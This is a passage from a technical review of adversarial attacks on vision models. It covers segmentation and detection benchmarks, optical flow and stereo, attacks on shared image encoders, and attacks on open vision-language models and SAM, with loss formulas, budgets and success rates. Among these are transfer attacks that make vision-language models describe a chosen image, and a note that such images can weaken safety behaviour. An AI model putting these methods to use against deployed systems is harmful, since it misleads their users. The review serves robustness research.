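| No attack | 71.28% | 69.85% |
| 10 | 28.79% | 26.00% |
| 20 | 17.3% | 24.75% |
| 40 | 9.29% | 23.86% |
| 100 | 3.95% | 22.8% |

The first network scores slightly better than the second both without an attack and after ten attack steps, so a test that stopped there would favor it. After 100 steps, its score falls almost to zero, while the second network loses only another three points. The attack budget was the same throughout, so the first network was never robust to changes of this size.

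Even a 100-step PGD attack may be too weak to measure a segmentation model's robustness. A PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, an adversarial training method that adds extra branches to the network, had an mIoU of 28.46% on PASCAL VOC after ten steps of PGD and 10.51% after 100. The SEA attack lowered it to 0.0%, and to 0.1% with a quarter of the budget.

A weak attack can also reverse the robustness ranking of two architectures. Agnihotri and colleagues found that an ordinary PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD, but less robust after five or more. CosPGD ranked DeepLabV3 higher after only three steps.

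### SemSegBench and DetecBench

Individual tests like these cover a handful of networks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Its 6,139 evaluations include blur, noise and simulated weather as well as adversarial attacks. The main adversarial tests used a budget of 8/255, 20 steps and a step size of 0.01. The attacks were PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for segmentation, and PGD with and without a random starting point for detection. The benchmark records the lowest score that any of these attacks produced.

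The segmentation models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). Accuracy on ordinary images rose over this period, but CosPGD lowered almost every model to nearly 0% mIoU on all three datasets where the researchers ran it. This shows that newer designs had not removed the weakness, but it also makes the benchmark useless for ranking the models, since differences between scores near zero mean little. The results of Croce and colleagues suggest that a budget of 1/255 or less would separate the models better.

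Mask2Former, a 2022 design that predicts whole regions instead of separate pixels, is an apparent exception that shows the same problem as the short attacks. It kept a slightly higher mIoU than other models under PGD, but the researchers could not run SegPGD or CosPGD on it because its code doesn't provide a loss for each pixel. When they ran 40 steps of PGD on ADE20K with a smaller budget of 2/255, Mask2Former fell to 0.35%, while a small version of SegFormer, a transformer from 2021, kept 3.8%. The researchers concluded that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack. Yet in their main analysis they cite its higher score as evidence that architecture matters more than size, a conclusion that the follow-up test undermines.

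The benchmark also includes attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, and models with higher ordinary accuracy did tend to be more robust to these. The attacks took 20 steps with a step size of 0.1. If 0.1 is the length of each step, they could move an image by at most 2, whereas changing every value of a 512 by 512 colour image by 8/255 produces a change of length 27.8. More accurate models may therefore have an advantage against much smaller changes but lose it at 8/255.

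The 61 detectors include Faster R-CNN, one of the networks that Xie and colleagues attacked, and designs as recent as 2024. Nearly all the tests used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. The most accurate detectors are descendants of DETR, which replaced fixed candidate boxes with learned queries for finding objects in the image. Apart from a few with a large Swin transformer as the backbone, these detectors were no more robust than older designs. A detector's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to its robustness under attack, since the researchers first describe a weak positive correlation between the two and then conclude that there is none.

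The choice of backbone seems to matter more for robustness than the choice of detector. TOOD, a detector from 2021, was relatively robust with Swin, a transformer backbone, but among the least robust with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional one. On average, though, transformer and convolutional backbones were similarly robust. Robustness was only moderately related to the number of parameters.

Under FGSM, a single-step attack, detectors with higher accuracy on ordinary images mostly also scored higher under attack. Under the 20-step attacks, this relationship was weak at best, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated how much progress on ordinary images improves robustness.

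The benchmark does not show whether segmentation or detection is more vulnerable, even though both halves use the same perturbation budget and number of steps. Two of the three segmentation attacks were designed for that task, while the detectors were tested only with PGD, a general-purpose attack. The researchers noticed that PGD's effect on detectors levelled off after about ten steps. By then it may have found nearly the worst perturbations, or it may have got stuck, as attacks on segmentation sometimes did before Croce and colleagues changed the search. mIoU and mAP also measure different things, so even equal percentages would not mean equal damage.

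### Motion and depth

Optical flow networks estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames, and stereo networks estimate depth from the difference between a left and a right image. FlowBench is a robustness benchmark for optical flow, and DispBench is one for stereo. Both kinds of network output continuous numbers, so there is no sharp line between right and wrong pixels, and SegPGD's division of pixels into those two groups doesn't apply. Researchers evaluate optical flow by the endpoint error, the distance in pixels between the predicted movement and a reference.

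Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT, an optical flow network from 2020, with a budget of 8/255 to make it estimate no motion anywhere in the scene. A lower endpoint error relative to this false target means a more successful attack. CosPGD reduced the average error to as little as 1.55 pixels on Sintel, a set of scenes from an animated film. On a driving scene from the KITTI dataset, 40 steps of ordinary PGD left parts of the original estimate intact, including the movement of a tree trunk. After 40 steps of CosPGD, the trunk had vanished from the estimate and a moving car had merged into the background.

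The attack on RAFT shows that the weakness extends to motion models, but not how widely. Its results can't be compared with the segmentation results because the attack was targeted and ran for twice as many steps as those in SemSegBench.

CosPGD may not be the best attack for outputs such as optical flow, where each pixel has two values, its horizontal and vertical movement. In a targeted attack, CosPGD applies a softmax to each pixel's prediction and target, which turns both into positive numbers that add up to 1. It then weights the pixel by one minus the cosine similarity between them. A predicted movement of (10, 10) and a target of (0, 0) both become (0.5, 0.5), so the pixel gets a weight of 0 although the prediction is far from the target. A prediction of (10, 0), which is closer to the target, gets a weight of about 0.29. The attack on RAFT still worked well, but a weight based on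 the endpoint error, the distance between the prediction and the target, might work better.

The problem is worse for a network that predicts a single depth value per pixel, because the softmax of one number is always 1, and so the similarity is too. An untargeted CosPGD attack then becomes ordinary PGD, and a targeted one has no gradient. The formula could still work on stereo networks that assign a probability to each of many candidate depths. Agnihotri and colleagues name stereo as a possible use, but their experiments covered segmentation, optical flow and image restoration.

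Depth also needs a different measure of harm. A stereo network usually predicts disparity, the horizontal shift $d$ of a point between the two images, and the distance follows from

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. Suppose that $fB$ is 400. An attack that lowers a disparity of 40 pixels to 38 moves an object from 10 metres to 10.5. The same two-pixel error at a disparity of 10 moves an object from 40 metres to 50. An average error in pixels treats the two as equal, so a stereo network could look fairly robust on that measure while an attacker shifts distant vehicles by many metres.

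## Attacks on general-purpose image encoders and open vision-language models

Each network in the segmentation, detection and motion benchmarks performs one task. Many newer systems instead share one general-purpose image encoder across tasks and add a small network, called a head, for each. Developers often download the encoder and keep its weights frozen because retraining it takes a lot of computation. Attacks on the earlier networks transferred best between those with the same backbone. A frozen public encoder makes attacks even easier, because the attacker can download the exact weights that the target uses.

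*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists CLIP as the encoder inside LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and DINOv2 as an encoder that learns from images alone. The survey covers many kinds of defence, but its demonstrations use ImageNet models such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, so evidence about other tasks has to come from direct attacks on the encoders.

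### How one change spreads to many tasks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each, called a patch token, plus a class token for the image as a whole. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked these vectors without using any head. Let $f(x)$ be the encoder's output, $\mu$ its average over a set of training images, and $\tilde z(x)=f(x)-\mu$. The attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

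$$\cos\big(\tilde z(x+\delta),\,\tilde z(x)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose $\tilde z$ is (3, 4), and one task's score is the first entry while another's is the second. If the attack reverses the vector to (−3, −4), both scores change sign. Ignoring any constant term, the same is true of every head that computes a weighted sum of the entries, so the attacker doesn't need to know the task. If the attack only rotates the vector 90 degrees, to (4, −3), the first task's score rises from 3 to 4 and only the second task fails. An attack that ignores the tasks therefore has to move the vector a long way to be sure that all of them fail.

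Pulfer and colleagues moved DINOv2's vectors far enough for their attack to work with a root-mean-square change in pixel values of 2.55 out of 255. The table shows classification accuracy and segmentation mIoU on PASCAL VOC, in percent, for two sizes of DINOv2.

| Attack on | ViT-S, classification | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, classification | ViT-B, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
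| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The attack on patch tokens did almost as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. On ViT-B it did slightly more damage to segmentation than the attack on the segmentation head, which suggests that the segmentation attack was not as strong as it could have been. The segmentation attack also did less damage to classification than the patch-token attack, leaving accuracy above 40%. Ordinary image changes did little damage to the same system, and the smaller model kept 94.5% accuracy on blurred images and 95.8% after JPEG compression.

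Attacks also reduced the smaller DINOv2's mean average precision at finding photographs of the same building from 82.1% to 0.6% on easy queries. For the largest version, which has over a billion parameters, it fell from 85.2% to 7.4%. CLIP's accuracy at classifying photographs from class names alone fell from 55.95% to 0.03%, which is consistent with its collapse as an out-of-distribution detector.

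Some heads resist attacks on the encoder's features. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images that use frozen encoders. The detectors largely resisted an attack on the encoder's output features but failed when the attack also took into account the linear layer that follows. This would be expected if the detectors depend on only a few directions of the feature vector. Even a white-box attack succeeded at most 62% of the time on the detector with DINOv2, which the paper attributes to the stability of DINOv2's features. That explanation is hard to reconcile with DINOv2's failures on classification and retrieval, so the particular head or its training may matter more.

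### Attacking attention

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, also attacked a step inside the encoder. Attention sets how much each token's new vector takes from every other token. From two sets of vectors, the queries $Q$ and the keys $K$, each of length $d_k$, a layer computes a table of weights

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

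in which every row adds up to 1. If $A'$ is the table for the altered image, the attack minimises the overlap $\sum_{r,c}A_{rc}A'_{rc}$ in the last layer, summed over that layer's parallel tables and leaving out the class token. If a clean row has the weights 0.9 and 0.1, its overlap with itself is 0.82, and its overlap with the swapped weights 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.18. The attack therefore shifts each token's weights towards parts of the image that contributed little before.

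The combined attack adds a loss for the distance between the embeddings (the encoder's vectors) of the clean and altered images, and balances the two losses at every step. As printed, the formula minimises this distance, which would pull the altered embedding back to its clean value, but the results only make sense if the attack increases it. Silva and colleagues ran the attack for 250 steps without labels or text.

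| Task and measure | Budget | No attack | Attention | Embedding | Both | Attack designed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16: success rate | 2/255 | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Finding captions, CLIP: no correct caption in top ten | 2/255 | – | 74.8% | 97.4% | 97.7% | – |
| Captioning, BLIP-2: CIDEr | 8/255 | 1.291 | 0.079 | 0.194 | 0.072 | – |
| Depth, DINOv2 ViT-B: error in metres | 8/255 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 2.74 |
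| Segmentation, DINOv2 ViT-B: mIoU | 8/255 | 45.0% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The caption retrieval test uses Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. The depth test uses NYU-Depth v2, a set of indoor scenes, and the segmentation test uses ADE20K. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

Silva and colleagues conclude that attacks on the embedding work better against semantic tasks, such as classification and retrieval, while attacks on attention work better against fine-grained ones, such as captioning, depth estimation and segmentation. They reason that fine-grained tasks depend on how parts of the image relate to each other. The pattern holds throughout the table, but some of the differences are small. With the smaller DINOv2, for example, the depth error was 1.50 metres under the attention attack and 1.44 under the embedding attack.

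The results of Pulfer and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that an attack may only need to reach the vectors that the head uses. Their attack on patch tokens did not target attention, yet it damaged segmentation more than their attack on the class token did. In practice, the distinction is of little help to a defender, because the combined attack came close to the better of its two parts on every task.

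The depth errors in the table are far from the worst case. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the smaller DINOv2 through its depth head with a budget of only 3/255, and the error on the same dataset rose from 0.55 to 6.41 metres. The strongest attack that Silva and colleagues tried on that size of encoder reached only 2.60 metres with a larger budget of 8/255, although the two papers may have used different depth heads.

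In both 2025 studies, the attacks' success depended heavily on having the right encoder. When Silva and colleagues tested adversarial images computed on one version of CLIP against three other models, the combined attack kept the best match from coming first in only 2.4% to 10.8% of searches. Pulfer and colleagues also found that attacks rarely transferred between encoders, and that transfer followed no clear pattern.

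### From pixels to a text answer

Most open vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector, which converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model processes them together with the user's question and produces the answer one word or word fragment at a time. Every step up to the word probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can follow the gradient from those probabilities back to the pixels.

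To spoil an answer, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, maximise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x+\delta,\,p\big),$$

where $p$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the words of the correct answer. To force a particular false answer, the attacker puts its words in place of $y$ and minimises the sum. This loss always supplies the correct earlier words. When the model answers a user, each word depends on the words it has actually produced, so one wrong word near the start can send the rest of the answer off course.

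Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA through both the encoder and the language model, and concluded that the harm passes mainly through the encoder. The altered image's features are already misleading when they reach the language model. An attacker can therefore save effort by attacking only the encoder. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) did this with four open models, whose encoders held 1.6% to 18% of the parameters. They either pushed the image's vectors away from their clean values or pulled them towards those of a randomly chosen target image. They then used a small language model to check whether the resulting description still fitted the original image, or fitted the target. Altered images can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

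| Model | Any wrong description, budget 0.05 | Description of the target, 0.05 | Description of the target, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM 7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The budgets are large, since 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255. The search for adversarial changes probably failed on Phi-3.5-Vision, which Zini and colleagues call highly robust to targeted attacks. Quadrupling the budget did not help at all, even though every change allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.20.

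Pulfer and colleagues used much smaller changes against PaliGemma, which joins the SigLIP encoder to Google's language model Gemma. They attacked only SigLIP. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions, multiplied by 100, and the percentage of correct answers on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

| Root-mean-square change, out of 255 | Captions | Yes/no questions | "How many" questions | Other questions |
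|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131.4 | 95.9 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| 1.4 | 33.0 | 83.4 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| 2.55 | 16.4 | 76.0 | 38.7 | 41.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 67.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 |

Captioning performance fell most, probably because a caption must describe the whole picture, while a question may be about one detail. Guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so 67.5% is worse than it looks.

The distance an attack moves an image's vectors only roughly predicts how much it damages the model's answer. Belousov and colleagues attacked PaliGemma's encoder with two methods, using the same loss and a budget of 3/255 for both. PGD lowered accuracy on the "other" questions from 77.1% to 51.8%. SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered it to 32.7%. PGD may have changed the vectors a lot in ways that matter little to the language model.

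*Mind the Spike* (2026) gives a more extreme example involving massive activations, a few values inside a model that are far larger than the rest. Changes of 1/255 to the image could switch these on or off nearly every time in Qwen3-VL, a recent open model. Yet the attack changed accuracy on VQAv2 by at most three percentage points in the three model sizes tested. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) tested six encoders that match images with text, and found almost no correlation (0.03) between how closely an attack aligned an image with its target and how much evidence of the target could be recovered. Tests of a vision-language model therefore have to check its answers, just as tests of a detector have to attack its score.

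### LLaVA against Llama 3.2 Vision

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, December 2025) compared two open models on 500 questions from VQAv2. LLaVA-1.5-13B passes CLIP's vectors through a simple projector. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger encoder and feeds its vectors into the language model through extra attention layers. Fox and colleagues attacked each complete model with 5 to 30 steps of PGD. The last two columns give the share of original accuracy that each model kept.

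| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy | LLaVA kept | Llama kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% | 92% | 85% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% | 90% | 77% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% | 88% | 85% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% | 77% | 87% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% | 59% | 75% |

(Llama's accuracy without an attack was 41.6% in the separate run for the largest budget.)

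Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust than LLaVA because it lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, especially at the two largest budgets. But perturbations that large are easy to see, and Llama had fewer points to lose because it started at 42.8%. LLaVA kept a larger share of its original accuracy at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and it gave more correct answers at every budget. On these figures, LLaVA, the more accurate model, was if anything also more robust to small perturbations.

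This comparison does not support even that conclusion. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompts or image processing explain most of the gap between that figure and theirs. The attack was also weak. A budget of 255/255 lets an attacker replace the photograph with any other picture, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4% at that budget. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255, which could not happen if the attack found the most damaging change at each budget.

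Two details of the method may help to explain this. The formula for the attack's loss includes the image and the question but not the correct answer, so the search may not have directly targeted the answer. The scoring was also lenient, counting an answer as correct if it contained a human answer as a string of letters or was contained in one, so "not sure" would pass for "no".

Malik and colleagues attacked captioning and question answering with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and report that strong attacks reduce the scores of undefended models of this kind to nearly zero. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, so their results are not directly comparable with the 79.0% that Fox and colleagues measured at 8/255, but that figure is still best read as a generous upper limit.

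### Open models of 2026

Newer open models are still vulnerable. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), a 300-step attack with a budget of 16/255 reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy to 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on question answering, measured on 300 photographs. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 through their intermediate layers, but measured the damage by text similarity, which can miss serious errors because texts such as "a red light" and "a green light" are very similar.

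In the widest test, *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) attacked six open models without using their weights. They computed changes to an image on three public encoders (CLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, and DINOv2) to make the models describe a chosen target image instead. The attack starts from a pattern that a trained generator produces and maximises the average similarity between the altered image and the target across all the encoders. An attack succeeded if another language model rated the similarity between the captions of the altered image and the target at least 0.5 out of 1. The table gives success rates with a budget of 16/255, for the three encoders and for a stronger set of five.

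| Model | Three encoders | Five encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 72.5% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 71.3% | 77.1% |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 68.2% | 73.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision 15B | 53.3% | 57.3% |

These rates are far above the 2.4% to 10.8% that Silva and colleagues reached with one encoder, although producing a chosen description is harder than causing any error. The earlier failures to transfer were thus poor evidence of safety. Attacking several encoders at once probably favours changes that exploit what the encoders share. In one experiment, a generator with four times as many parameters fitted the public encoders better, but its changes worked less well on the six models, which supports this explanation.

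With the perturbation budget reduced to 8/255, the average success rate of the three-encoder attack fell from 69.0% to 25.4%. None of these studies attacked DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 on its own, although they are the successors of two widely used encoders. The results on newer vision-language models give no reason to expect that these two are immune, but do not measure the encoders' robustness.

### Full access and deployed products

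A white-box attack on an open model applies directly to any product that runs the same weights on the same pixels. If a product shares only the encoder, the attacker doesn't need the rest of the product, but the attack's success depends on how much the developer has changed the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues computed image changes on three original encoders and tested them on copies fine-tuned either with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them, or with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The table gives classification accuracy on the attacked images.

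| Encoder | Original | Fine-tuned with LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

A copy adapted with little computation therefore keeps most of the original encoder's vulnerability. Full fine-tuning protected the copies against adversarial images computed on the original, but an attacker who obtained the new weights could compute new ones. Full fine-tuning is also less attractive in a vision-language model, because changing the encoder can make its outputs incompatible with the language model.

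Products also resize, crop or compress the images they receive, which can disrupt a precisely computed change. Belousov and colleagues found that JPEG compression raised DINOv2's accuracy under the PGD attack from 0% to 52.7%. Under SIA, an attack whose changes are meant to survive such processing, accuracy after compression was only 2.8%. Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations raised LLaVA's performance from near zero to about the level of specially trained robust models. Their attacker knew the model's weights but not that the images would be transformed. An attacker who knew this could account for the transformations when computing the change, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against such an attacker.

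Researchers with full access to a model can find a fault in its weights, but they cannot tell from this how often attacks would succeed on a product whose encoder, image processing and instructions are unknown. Attacks developed on a public encoder may also not work on some products. Gupta and Passerone describe early-fusion models, which place images and text in one shared space from the start instead of encoding them separately. An attacker may have no ready-made encoder to download for such a model, but its answers still depend on the pixels, and anyone who has its weights can use the gradient to search for an adversarial image.

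## Universal attacks on promptable segmentation models

A promptable segmentation model outlines the object a user indicates. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes clicks or a box on an image and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object, without a class label. SAM 2 extends this to video. The user prompts the first frame, and the model tracks the object through the rest. SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "white car", and returns a mask for every matching object. The weights of all three are public, so an attacker can use their gradients.

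### Unknown prompts and a memory

The attacker has to alter the image before the user chooses a prompt, and a change that spoils the mask for a click may leave the mask for a box intact. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted an attack on SAM as successful only if the masks for a point and for a box both overlapped the original masks by less than half. On COCO images with a budget of 16/255, an attack computed with point prompts succeeded 11.4% of the time, one computed with box prompts 35.7%, and their own 60.2%. Their attack sets each channel of the encoder's output to zero in turn to find the channels that matter most for both kinds of prompt, then pushes those channels towards their negative values.

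When segmenting video, SAM 2 stores features of the first frame and several recent ones, and combines them with the current frame before predicting a mask. If a perturbation hides an object in one frame, the stored features can help the model find it again in the next. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that DarkSAM, a universal attack designed for SAM, cut SAM's score on two video datasets by 98.25% but SAM 2's by only 22.26%.

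### One pattern for SAM 2

They responded with UAP-SAM2, which computes a single pattern for every frame of every video. The training procedure has three parts:

1. It divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each, so that the pattern cannot depend on one particular prompt.
2. Within a frame, it pushes the object's pixels towards the background side of the decision. It also moves the encoder's features away from those of the original frame and towards those of frames from other videos.
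3. Between frames, it lowers the cosine similarity between the features of successive altered frames, so that the memory fits the current frame less and less well.

(As printed, minimising the formulas for the feature losses would raise the similarities that the attack is meant to lower. The description and the results fit the opposite sign.)

The perturbation budget was 10/255, and each video test used 15 consecutive frames from each of 100 videos. Without an attack, SAM 2's mIoU averaged above 76% over the video and image tests. The table gives mIoU in percent for the smallest SAM 2 on attacked videos, and every result in it comes from testing with point prompts.

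| Dataset | Best earlier attack | UAP-SAM2, computed with points | UAP-SAM2, computed with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 42.6 | 37.0 | 45.2 |
| DAVIS | 52.3 | 42.5 | 49.0 |
| MOSE | 50.8 | 33.7 | 49.1 |

The pattern also works with prompt types that were not used to compute it, though less well. On YouTube-VOS, the best earlier attack was UAPGD, a general method designed for classifiers, which came within six points of UAP-SAM2. SAM 2 therefore resisted DarkSAM largely because of weaknesses in DarkSAM itself.

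### Concept prompts in SAM 3

Given a phrase, SAM 3 proposes candidate masks and also estimates whether the concept occurs in the image at all. The final score of candidate $i$ is

$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a raw output into a probability, $\ell_i$ belongs to the candidate and $p$ to the presence of the concept. Suppose that the model keeps candidates scoring above 0.5. A candidate with probability 0.9 and a presence of 0.9 scores 0.81. If an attack lowers the presence to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45 and the model discards every candidate, however accurate its mask.

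AdvPCS, from September 2026, attacks both factors. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) try several wordings, clicks and box sizes for each object. For each prompt type, they keep the prompt to which SAM 3 still responds most strongly, then push the presence and candidate probabilities for those prompts towards 1%. For video, they add a loss that makes the memory change from frame to frame in a different direction than it would without the attack.

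They used a budget of 10/255 and computed the patterns only on SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM 3. The table shows SAM 3's mIoU before and after the attack, in percent.

| Prompt and test set | Video | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase, SA-Co | 68.5 → 0.0 | 87.5 → 0.1 |
| Point, YouTube-VOS | 85.3 → 6.3 | 74.2 → 0.1 |
| Point, DAVIS | 69.7 → 7.9 | 68.2 → 0.3 |
| Box, YouTube-VOS | 88.3 → 39.6 | 88.2 → 4.2 |
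| Box, DAVIS | 88.1 → 41.1 | 88.0 → 4.0 |

One pattern clearly works on unseen images, since it was computed without YouTube-VOS or DAVIS. The evidence for unseen concepts is weaker. Zhou and colleagues tested phrases only on SA-Co and do not describe keeping any concepts out of training. They quote 17.48% on YouTube-VOS and 25.90% on DAVIS as results for text prompts, but their table lists both under point prompts.

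*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026), which appeared a month earlier, comes closer to testing new concepts. Wang and colleagues computed a pattern with a budget of 8/255 from 100 images with up to four phrases each, or at most 400 in total. On other images from five datasets, the pattern lowered the average precision of SAM 3's masks from 59.4% to 18.7%. On RefCOCO, where the prompts describe particular objects, precision fell from 57.3% to 13.8%. Many of the test phrases were probably new, but they were not scored separately. With a single phrase per training image, average precision fell only to 46.0%, so the pattern needs a variety of phrases to generalise.

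The shared encoder seems to be the main weak point, as it was in the attacks on CLIP and DINOv2, because the loss that moves the encoder's features contributed most to the attack. Wang and colleagues describe the presence estimate as a critical new weakness, but attacking it alone reduced precision less than attacking the candidates' probabilities alone (to 57.3% versus 37.5%). Attacking the product of the two reduced precision to 18.7%.

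The two studies' results for UAP-SAM2 also differ. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the attack for SAM 3, it lowered average precision only to 56.8%. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it lowered average mIoU on images from 81.7% to 11.6%. The difference is probably due to the amount of training. Wang and colleagues allowed each attack two updates on each of 100 images, while the AdvPCS experiments made 15 passes through 1,500 frames and used a slightly larger budget. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore poor evidence that SAM 3 resists UAP-SAM2.

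### Attacking the stages of video segmentation

AdvPCS left SAM 3 with about 40% overlap on videos with box prompts, compared with 4% on images. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for why video models withstand some attacks. In the first frame, a video model turns the prompt into a mask, encodes the mask with the frame, and stores the result permanently. In later frames, it usually gets no prompt and relies on its memory. Earlier attacks either concentrated on the first frame or used the same objective for all frames, so they did not match this process.

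They also tended to target the visible mask, which can be empty while the memory still holds the object. Suppose an attack lowers the object's probability from 0.95 to 0.4 while the background stays at 0.01. At a threshold of 0.5, the mask is empty. But the model stores the underlying values, which are still forty times higher for the object than for the background, so it may recover the object later.

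Their attack, AUV, targets the memory directly. Let $E$ be the features that the model stores for the clean first frame, $E_\emptyset$ those that it would store with an empty mask, and $\tilde E$ those for the altered frame, each with $n$ entries. The first-frame loss is

$$\frac{\|\tilde E-E_\emptyset\|^2}{n}+\exp\Big(-\frac{10\,\|\tilde E-E\|^2}{n}\Big).$$

Minimising this loss makes the memory less like the clean memory and more like that of a scene without the object. In later frames, the model combines each frame with its memory to produce features, and AUV minimises the variance of these features across positions. If the features are alike at every position, they don't indicate where the object is.

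To test the mismatch, Shen and colleagues computed patterns for one stage or for both and applied them to different parts of the video. The table gives J&F, the average of mask overlap and outline accuracy, for SAM 3 on DAVIS. The user's prompt was a complete mask, the budget was 10/255, and the score without an attack was 92.2.

| Pattern computed for | Applied to first frame | Applied to later frames | Applied to all frames |
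|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later frames | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

A pattern computed for later frames does little damage in the first frame, so the stages need different attacks. UAP-SAM2, trained under the same conditions and applied to all frames, left a score of 55.4. Most of AUV's advantage appears when it trains for only one stage, which suggests that its choice of target in the memory matters more than tailoring the attack to both stages. AUV lowered the score on DAVIS with box prompts from 89.1 to 7.6, so the overlap that remained under AdvPCS did not mean that box prompts offer lasting protection.

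AUV also takes effect sooner than UAP-SAM2. It cut the score by at least half in 89.2% of the frames that SAM 3 normally tracked, starting on average 5.5% of the way through. UAP-SAM2 did so in 35.9% of those frames, starting on average 52.5% of the way through.

One pattern can work for many prompts because different prompts for the same object leave similar features in memory. Shen and colleagues indicated the same object to SAM 3 with a mask, a point and a box. Across these prompts, the features stored in memory had cosine similarities above 0.98, while those used to draw the output mask had similarities of 0.61 to 0.86. A pattern computed only with mask prompts also worked against phrases, lowering a combined score for detection and tracking from 60.7 to 8.5 on one part of SA-Co's video test. No phrases were used to compute the pattern, though its training videos may have contained objects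 of the same kinds. This is the best evidence so far that an attacker doesn't need to know which concept a user will name.

Universal patterns need larger pixel changes than attacks computed for one image. At 4/255, AUV left a score of 55.6 on DAVIS, and the pattern of Wang and colleagues left average precision at 56.7%, close to its normal level.

### Steering a tracker to the wrong object

DistractAttack, from *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026), tries to move the mask onto something else in the scene. It runs SAM 2.1, a later release of SAM 2, on the clean and altered video in parallel, and looks for regions that resemble the target, appear in the model's discarded alternative masks, or draw the model's attention away from the target. It then suppresses the target's mask, raises the mask on the most persistent of these regions, and makes the target's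 features resemble theirs.

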